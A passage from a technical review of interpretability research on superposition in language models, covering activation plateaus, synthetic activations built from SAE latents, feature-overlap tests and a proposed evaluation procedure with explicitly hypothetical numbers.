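Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested the prediction about small disturbances on GPT-2 small. They took the last token's activation early in the model, rotated it gradually towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed. When they started from a real activation, the predictions hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a flat region they call an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau.

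A reader objected that plateaus would appear even without superposition. A model that predicts well must give similar answers for similar inputs, and a small random push barely changes the reading along any particular direction. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an activation in GPT-2's 768 dimensions contains 60 active features of strength 1. Turning it by 40 degrees towards a uniformly random direction lowers the reading of each active feature to 0.77 and adds noise of typically 0.18 to every reading. A threshold of 0.5 would still correctly classify most features as active or inactive, whether the model had 768 orthogonal features or many thousands of overlapping ones. Heimersheim accepted that the result doesn't show whether the model uses superposition, but argued that some mechanism must still be suppressing the noise.

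Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced this suppression to the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the parts of each layer that contain the neurons. They moved an activation gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another that differed only in the last token. For some pairs of prompts, the output stayed near the first prompt's (a plateau), then switched abruptly to the second's. For others, it changed steadily. Where there were plateaus, each layer made them flatter and the switch sharper. Holding the feedforward blocks' output at its average removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect. The suppression therefore comes from the neurons' nonlinearity, as the theory assumes.

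The plateaus also appear to be much larger than polytopes, the regions within which the same neurons stay switched on, according to *Characterizing stable regions* (2024). An activation can therefore cross many polytopes without the model's output changing much.

The most recent study, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), compared real activations with several kinds of artificial ones in current models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The artificial activations most like the real ones were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The study measured how much a block of layers lengthened each activation. Real activations usually grew moderately, while the artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer, this difference alone ranked a real activation above an artificial one 96.5% of the time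 in Qwen 3 8B, 98.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7% in OLMo 3 7B.

As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. The growth rates might also converge simply because every layer adds its own output to the activation, so after enough layers the artificial starting point makes up only a small part of it. Either way, the experiment shows that models treat real activations differently from others with the same covariance, but it doesn't link this difference to features or the overlaps between them.

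### Activations built from SAE latents

Heimersheim and Mendel also expected a model to react sooner to a push along real features than to a random push. As a stand-in for features, they pushed one real activation towards another, and the model's predictions did change sooner than with random targets. But Daniel Lee (2024) pointed out that they had formed their baseline directions by subtracting the original activation, so each push also erased what was already there. With a better baseline, Heimersheim became less confident in the result and wrote that the choice of baseline might largely explain the difference.

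*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that directions from SAEs with a low L0 affected the output more than those from SAEs with a high L0. But SAEs with too low an L0 blend correlated features into single latents, and pushing along several features at once might well have a larger effect than pushing along one, so the result doesn't establish that low-L0 dictionaries are closer to the model's features.

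In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether the overlaps between latents affect the model. They encoded a real activation with an SAE, replaced its active latents with others at the same strengths, and decoded the result into an artificial activation. In one version, each replacement fired about as often as the latent it replaced. In another, they matched only the strongest latent for frequency and chose the others so that their overlaps with it were the same as in the real activation. They also chose the new strongest latent to have an overlap of about 0.42 with the old one, the average similarity between two real activations.

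They then pushed real activations in GPT-2 small towards these artificial targets and noted the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. They ran the test once with steps of fixed length and once with steps that each covered 1% of the way to the target. The gap in the table is the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of these steps for each artificial target and the one for real targets. A gap of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they are entirely separate.

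| Target | Mean step, fixed length | Gap | Mean step, % of distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| Normal distribution, matched covariance | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched for overlap | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |
| Matched for overlap, except between old and new strongest latent | 50.2 | 0.31 | 54.5 | 0.17 |

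With fixed steps, matching the overlaps brings the gap down to 0.11, and Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than an arbitrary collection of latents. But most of this improvement comes from distance. The overlap of 0.42 with the original's strongest latent puts the target closer to the starting point, so a push of a given length covers more of the way. Dropping that one requirement brings the gap back to 0.31. When distance no longer counts, random latents do about as well as any of the matched ones. (The paper's text ranks them below the matched versions, but its table doesn't.)

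The remaining difference is between latents and the normal distribution. Even random latents come much closer to real activations than covariance-matched noise does, so decoder directions contain something that affects the model beyond the overall shape of its activations. There is little evidence that the overlaps between these directions matter.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed real and artificial activations in random directions and looked for plateaus. Real activations had the flattest ones. Artificial activations with matched overlaps did no better than random draws from a normal distribution, and those matched only for frequency did worse. The researchers suggest that the artificial activations may lack information about which latents fire together. Their method also preserved only the overlaps with the strongest latent, not those among the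 others. Both tests covered a single early layer of one small model.

### A test for privileged directions

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, compares single directions with mixtures instead of real targets with random ones. If a model is insensitive to small disturbances but responds to its own features, a push along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally large push split between two.

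They built candidate directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and averaged the difference in activation over at least 30 pairs. For each pair of candidate directions, they measured how large a push each needs to leave the plateau, and how large a push various mixtures need. If x and y are the two parts of the mixed push, each divided by the size that direction needs alone, the edge of the plateau should follow

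xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

When p = 2, the edge of the plateau is a circle, so an even mixture of the two directions needs the same size of push to leave the plateau as either direction alone. When p is above 2, the edge bulges towards a square, and mixtures need a larger push. For an even mixture, the push must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for a single direction.

The exponent was about 2.3 for directions from prompt pairs. At that value, a mixture has to be 4.6% larger than a push along one direction to have the same effect. If the model responded only to the larger of the two parts, the figure would be 41%. The effect is therefore small, but it was consistent across six models from different developers. The exponent was also above 2 for decoder directions from Gemma Scope, though lower than for prompt pairs. These directions were tested only on Gemma 2 9B, with the 33 most active latents at layer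 2. For principal axes and random directions, the exponent was about 2. The random control mainly checks the fitting method, because a mixture of two isotropic random directions is another random direction. The principal axes are a better control because they reflect the structure of the activations but need not be features.

The researchers also tested the method on a toy model with known features. The exponent was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as they rotated those directions away from the features. The low value for decoder directions may therefore mean that they are only roughly aligned with the directions the model uses.

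This intervention provides the most specific evidence from language models that later layers respond more strongly to candidate features than to mixtures of them, but it doesn't show that the model benefits from superposition. With p = 2, the response can single out at most m perpendicular axes. An exponent above 2 removes that limit, but doesn't show that the model singles out more than m directions, because a model with exactly m orthogonal features and a threshold on each would also have an exponent above 2. The method also makes the two directions exactly perpendicular before mixing them, so it can't show whether overlaps between features affect how well the model reads them.

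### When interference causes mistakes

None of these experiments tested whether a language model's predictions get worse when its features are made to overlap more. The closest evidence comes from other networks and from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a mistake.

Overlapping features make such attacks easier because an attacker can make interference add up when it would normally cancel. In the earlier set of 16,384 random directions at width 2,304, the mean absolute overlap is 0.0166. To raise the reading of an absent feature by 0.5, an attacker could change every other feature by 0.0018, up or down according to the sign of its overlap. As a vector of feature strengths, these changes have a length of 0.24, compared with 10 for an input with 100 features of strength 1. If the directions were orthogonal, changing the other features would not affect the reading.

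Elhage and colleagues saw this in their toy models, where vulnerability to small attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues also describe controlled experiments by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) on small classifiers with a narrow layer. The successful attacks lay close to the direction calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks designed for one network fooled another more often when the two networks had more similar overlaps, with success rates from 5% to 98%. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own dimension, the directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In these networks, the overlaps clearly affect the output, and sharing dimensions makes the networks more vulnerable to attack.

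Kong and colleagues (2026) reduced sharing in a different way, by splitting neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy on logic tasks rose, most of all where the neurons had represented many features, and similar splits improved some image classifiers. Random splits helped almost as much as deliberate ones. The experiment suggests that collisions between features reduce accuracy and that it matters less which features collide. However, it changed the neurons and didn't measure angles between features.

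The evidence that superposition makes larger image models vulnerable to adversarial attacks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial examples. They found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features from the spread of activity across SAE latents, and found that this number can increase when training makes a network more robust. Both measures depend on the SAE as well as the network, so the disagreement could come from the SAEs.

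## What would a sound test look like, step by step?

The procedure below combines controls that are scattered across separate papers. No published study seems to have run all of it. Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree, the number of recoverable features per dimension, for any trained network. The worked example uses invented results for one layer of width 2,304 and dictionaries with 16,384 latents.

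### Stating the claim in numbers

Researchers should decide what counts as nearly orthogonal before they see any overlaps, or they could pick a limit that fits the result. In the hypothetical case, the geometric claim is that at least 99% of pairs of directions have an overlap between −0.1 and 0.1. Random directions would pass easily, so passing doesn't show that training arranged the directions.

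This limit also doesn't guarantee that features are readable. If 100 features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps by 0.1 with the feature being read, with random signs, the typical interference is √100 × 0.1 = 1, as large as the signal. The hypothetical case therefore has a second limit, a root-mean-square overlap of at most 0.03 among latents that fire together, which keeps the typical interference to 0.3.

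To test the claim about number, Shi and colleagues would fix the list of features, the layer, the required accuracy, the permitted kind of reader and the text. The claim holds for this layer if one reader recovers more than 2,304 listed features with the required accuracy. A failed attempt doesn't refute it, because another permitted reader might succeed. The list can't include combinations of other listed features, since "red triangle" is readable wherever "red" and "triangle" are. It also needs features other than token identity, which can be read even from an untrained model.

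The main comparison should also be chosen in advance. Three summaries of the overlaps and four null models make 12 comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 46%. Here the main comparison is between the dictionary's nearest-neighbour overlaps and those of random directions with the same covariance as the activations.

### Training the dictionaries

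A reasonable design uses two dictionary sizes (16,384 and 32,768 latents) and three values of L0 (50, 100 and 200), with five seeds for each combination and no penalty on overlap.

Changing the seed exposes directions that depend on the starting weights. Changing the size exposes splitting, composition and hedging, and changing L0 exposes blends of correlated features. Absorption can persist through all three changes, so the design also includes five Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, bringing the total to 35 dictionaries.

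Training 35 dictionaries is practical. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained a dictionary with 32,768 latents on 300 million tokens in about three hours on one H100 graphics processor. At that rate, all 35 would take about 105 hours. The paper warns that such short runs may not have converged. Its runs of 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours each, so 35 would take about 420 hours.

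Stopping training too early can create false evidence of superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes toy models with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where every feature can have its own dimension. When each feature was active on only 1% of inputs, 82% of the features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. At 1,500 steps, these rare features had received too few updates. Dictionaries may have the same problem, so a sound test should measure overlaps only after they have stopped changing.

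### Calibrating the whole pipeline

Before applying the procedure to a language model, researchers should run it on synthetic activations whose Gram matrix they know. Otherwise they can't tell whether a result comes from the model or from the procedure.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide most of what this test needs. Their synthetic benchmark can optionally push its random feature directions further apart, and it measures how much they overlap by averaging each direction's largest absolute overlap with any other.

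The calibration needs a second set of directions with known clusters. Suppose there are 65,536 features in families of four. Each family has a shared direction c, and each member also has a direction u of its own, at right angles to c. The feature direction is then

w = √0.3 c + √0.7 u

Two members of a family overlap by 0.3, and members of different families overlap only by chance. The root-mean-square overlap is 0.0209, almost the same as the 0.0208 for random directions, but a direction's typical overlap with its nearest neighbour rises from about 0.09 to 0.30.

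If a perfect dictionary held a random quarter of the features, it would lack all three relatives of about 42% of the features it held (0.75³). The calibration therefore also shows how many clusters the pipeline can be expected to find.

The test should use each set of directions twice, once with independent features and once with features that form hierarchies. Orthogonal directions with hierarchical features are the hardest case because of absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a similar check in a toy model with 50 features in 40 dimensions. They subtracted the known overlaps between features from the measured similarities, which left the mixing that the SAE had added. The average overlap within the dictionary was roughly lowest at the correct L0, even though the true features overlapped.

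If the pipeline reports clusters in the nearly orthogonal data, or misses them in the clustered data, its result on a language model can't be trusted. Estimating how often these errors occur requires repeated runs. Even if the pipeline raised no false alarms on 20 nearly orthogonal data sets, its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

A test that works on one synthetic data generator may not work on another. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested whether benchmark scores ranked SAEs in the same order as their true feature recovery. For one benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.90 on one version of the synthetic data and −0.10 on another, where features were active more often. Calibration data should therefore cover a range of feature frequencies and strengths.

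A model trained on a board game is an intermediate case, because the network is real but the board position is known. Shi and colleagues review work by Karvonen and colleagues in which the best chess dictionaries scored 0.48 for covering known board properties. Dictionaries from an untrained network scored 0.11, and linear classifiers on the trained network's activations scored 0.98. Some apparent successes came from easy cases, and one early-layer score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares. Labelled features in text need a similar check for properties that are obvious from the words themselves.

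### Measuring overlaps among matched latents

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 15,000 are live. Of the live latents, 8,000 have a one-to-one match in each of the other four seeds, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for both encoder and decoder. Of those 8,000, 6,000 also have a match at the other size and the other values of L0.

The threshold of 0.9 is stricter than the usual 0.7, so a fully absorbed direction no longer matches a correct one. Directions can still pass if the absorption is weak or if all the dictionaries share it.

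The 6,000 latents form 18 million pairs. Suppose the activations have an effective dimension of 1,600, and each latent overlaps by 0.3 with three related latents. Suppose also that pairs of related latents make up 2% of the pairs that fire together. The measurements would then be roughly as follows.

| Measure | Isotropic random directions | Random directions with the activations' covariance | Hypothetical dictionary |
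|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square overlap | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Pairs beyond ±0.1 | 0.0002% | 0.006% | 0.056% |
| Typical nearest neighbour | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Root-mean-square overlap among latents that fire together | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.049 |

The dictionary passes the first limit, since 99.94% of pairs are within ±0.1. It fails the second, because 0.049 is above 0.03. There are few close pairs, but they fire together often enough to push the second value over its limit.

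The first two columns rule out chance and the shape of the activations as explanations for the close neighbours. Shuffling the directions among the latents would lower the value in the last row from 0.049 to about 0.026, so the directions of latents that fire together overlap more than those of other latents in the same dictionary.

Comparing with random directions still doesn't show what SAE training does to data without sparse features. To test this, researchers can train SAEs on normally distributed activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and on activations from an untrained model, then repeat the matching. According to Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues had already compared normally distributed data with GPT-2 activations, and found that reconstruction error fell much more slowly with dictionary size on the normally distributed data. If the SAEs trained on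 control data also had reproducible neighbours at 0.30, the hypothetical result would not be evidence of anything the model had learned.

### Why 18 million pairs are not 18 million observations

About 10,000 of the hypothetical pairs have an overlap beyond ±0.1. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of that count would be about √10,000 = 100, or 1%. But one latent that leans towards a common direction can overlap this much with 20 others, which adds 20 pairs to the count at once.

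To see the effect, write the result for a pair of latents as

xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if the overlap is beyond the limit and 0 otherwise. The average is μ, aᵢ is latent i's tendency to have close neighbours, and eᵢⱼ is what remains. For N latents, the variance of the average over all pairs is

4σₐ²/N + 2σₑ²/(N(N − 1))

where σₐ and σₑ are the standard deviations of the a and e terms. The second term shrinks with the number of pairs, but the first shrinks only with the number of latents. For isotropic random directions the first term is zero, because every direction has the same chance of close neighbours. The simple formula therefore works for that null model and fails for a real dictionary.

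Resampling latents estimates both terms. Each repetition draws 6,000 latents at random from the original 6,000, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the share over all pairs in the sample, excluding pairs of a latent with its own copy because their overlap is always 1. The spread of the results over a thousand repetitions gives the standard error. If latents come in families, whole families should be drawn together. For nearest neighbours, each latent should keep its value from the full set, because missing or repeated latents would change a recomputed value.

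If the number of close neighbours in the hypothetical case has a standard deviation of 3 across latents, the standard error is about 2%, twice the simple estimate.

Resampling one dictionary can't show how much another training run would differ. Suppose the shares of pairs beyond ±0.1 in the five seeds are 0.045%, 0.050%, 0.056%, 0.062% and 0.067%. Their standard deviation is about 0.009 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.004 points, or 7% of the average. That is seven times the error calculated from the number of pairs. Results for different sizes and values of L0 shouldn't be averaged in the same way, because a systematic difference between them would be a sign of a dictionary artefact. Even 35 dictionaries from one layer are evidence about only that layer of one model.

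### How large a difference must be

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* provides a rule for deciding when a difference between two SAEs counts. For the audit, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated the standard deviation s. The difference between two scores varies √2 times as much as one score. With s estimated from only five runs, the usual 95% multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78, so two single scores must differ by at least

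2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

| Benchmark, on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts with five latents, 113 data sets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Classifying texts with one latent, five data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a misleading cue, ten latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one classifier but not related ones, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

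By this rule, OrtSAE's improvement from 0.308 to 0.322 at removing a misleading cue on Gemma is too small to count if the researchers deleted ten latents and ran the test once. The audit recommends not using the last two benchmarks at all. In synthetic tests of the misleading-cue benchmark, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an SAE with perfect directions and activations.

Differences between training runs can be a larger problem than benchmark noise. The audit compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, with three training seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction or the share of live latents.

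In the audit's control with shuffled decoder directions, classification with five latents stayed at 0.86 and interpretability at 0.79, but the disentanglement score on the editing test with Paris and Tokyo fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The editing test is more useful here because it depends more on the decoder directions, although nearly frozen SAEs have done well on the same kind of test.

The rule can also be applied to overlaps, but s must then come from separate training runs, because the overlaps of a finished dictionary don't vary from one measurement to the next. The audit's formula gives a threshold of 2.27 s for three seeds of each SAE and 1.46 s for five. (The paper gives about 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which don't follow from its formula.) Suppose the typical nearest-neighbour overlap is 0.30 for the BatchTopK SAEs and 0.27 for the Matryoshka SAEs, with s = 0.01. Five seeds of each are enough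 to establish the difference of 0.03, since the threshold is 0.015. One seed of each would be too few, since the threshold would be 0.039. A small part of the closeness would then depend on the SAE's design, but 0.27 is still far above the 0.09 expected from the covariance.

### Intervening on the model

A direction can reappear in every dictionary even if the model doesn't use it in its computation. The first check replaces the activation with a reconstruction from the 6,000 matched latents and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. If they get much worse, the measured overlaps describe only a small part of what the model uses.

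Explained variance can't replace this check. Shi and colleagues review a report by Gurnee and colleagues, who used effects on the model's output to isolate a small component of concept vectors, typically 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this component for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

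The next step is to test individual latents by switching them off where they fire and adding their directions where they don't. Both tests are necessary because some of the silent latents in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* could still control a feature.

A sound test would also check whether the overlaps affect the output. Suppose the latents for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" have directions v₁ and v₂ with an overlap of 0.3. A push of strength 1 along v₁ raises the reading along v₂ by 0.3. If the model reads "Wednesday" along v₂, the push should have some of the same effect on the output as a push of 0.3 along v₂. This side effect should disappear with a push along v₁ − 0.3v₂, which doesn't change the reading along v₂. If it remains, it probably comes from the related meanings of the words. If the first push has no side effect, the overlap may be an artefact, or the model may read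 "Wednesday" along a different direction that doesn't overlap with v₁.

Shi and colleagues describe a related study in which Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the data closest to toxic features cut the number of harmful outputs from 87 to 57, a larger drop than removing examples at random produced. The overlaps therefore had some predictive value, but a language model that didn't use them chose examples to remove about equally well.

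None of these interventions tests whether the model benefits from superposition, which requires a comparison with an orthogonal arrangement at the same width. A rough comparison would rebuild the activation once from all the matched latents and once from at most 2,304 of them, moved to exact right angles. The later layers would need the same amount of further training in both cases to adapt to the new activations. A lower loss with the full set would support the claim that the model benefits from superposition.

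### Six levels of claim about a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, and each needs its own evidence.

| Level | What it claims | Step that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Represented | Some reader predicts the feature better from the activation than without it | Reading labelled features |
| 2. Accessible | A stated kind of reader recovers it to a stated accuracy | Reading labelled features, with the limits fixed in advance |
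| 3. Identified | Its direction has been found | Calibration and matching |
| 4. Replaceable | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Reconstruction from matched latents |
| 5. Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route | Switching latents off and adding their directions |
| 6. Explains the computation | The account predicts the results of new interventions | Predicting side effects from overlaps |

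A result at one level doesn't necessarily imply the results at the levels below it. A feature can be readable even if its direction can't be identified, and a reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing how the model computes it.

An overlap measures the angle between two feature directions, so the geometric claim depends on level 3. Researchers can test level 3 directly only on synthetic data, where they know the true directions. In a language model, the directions must match across dictionaries, but a match doesn't prove that they are the true ones. A direction can also meet level 3 with the wrong sign, which would turn an overlap of 0.3 into −0.3, so researchers have to check that each latent fires when its feature is present.

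### What each outcome would mean

| Outcome | Nearly orthogonal | More features than dimensions | Benefit to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline fails calibration, or few latents match | Open | Open | Open |
| Overlaps are within both limits and no higher than in the null models | Supported, but chance may be enough to explain it | Open | Open |
| Most pairs are within ±0.1, but latents that fire together exceed the second limit | Supported for most pairs, not for those most likely to interfere | Open | Open |
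| More than 1% of pairs exceed ±0.1 in every dictionary, and calibration rules out an artefact | Evidence against | Open, since overlapping features can still be readable | Open |
| One reader recovers more than 2,304 independent features from the trained model but not from an untrained one | Depends on the overlaps | Supported | Open |
| Readers recover fewer than 2,304 listed features | Depends on the overlaps | Open, since the list or the reader may be inadequate | Open |
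| Pushing one feature affects another as their overlap predicts | The measured overlap is probably the model's own | Open | Open |
| The full set gives a lower loss than the orthogonal set after equal further training | Depends on the overlaps | Open, unless the reading test also succeeds | Supported |

The hypothetical dictionary belongs in the third row. Its 6,000 reproducible directions outnumber the 2,304 dimensions, but some of those directions may be combinations of a smaller set of features, so the count doesn't establish that the model stores more features than it has dimensions.
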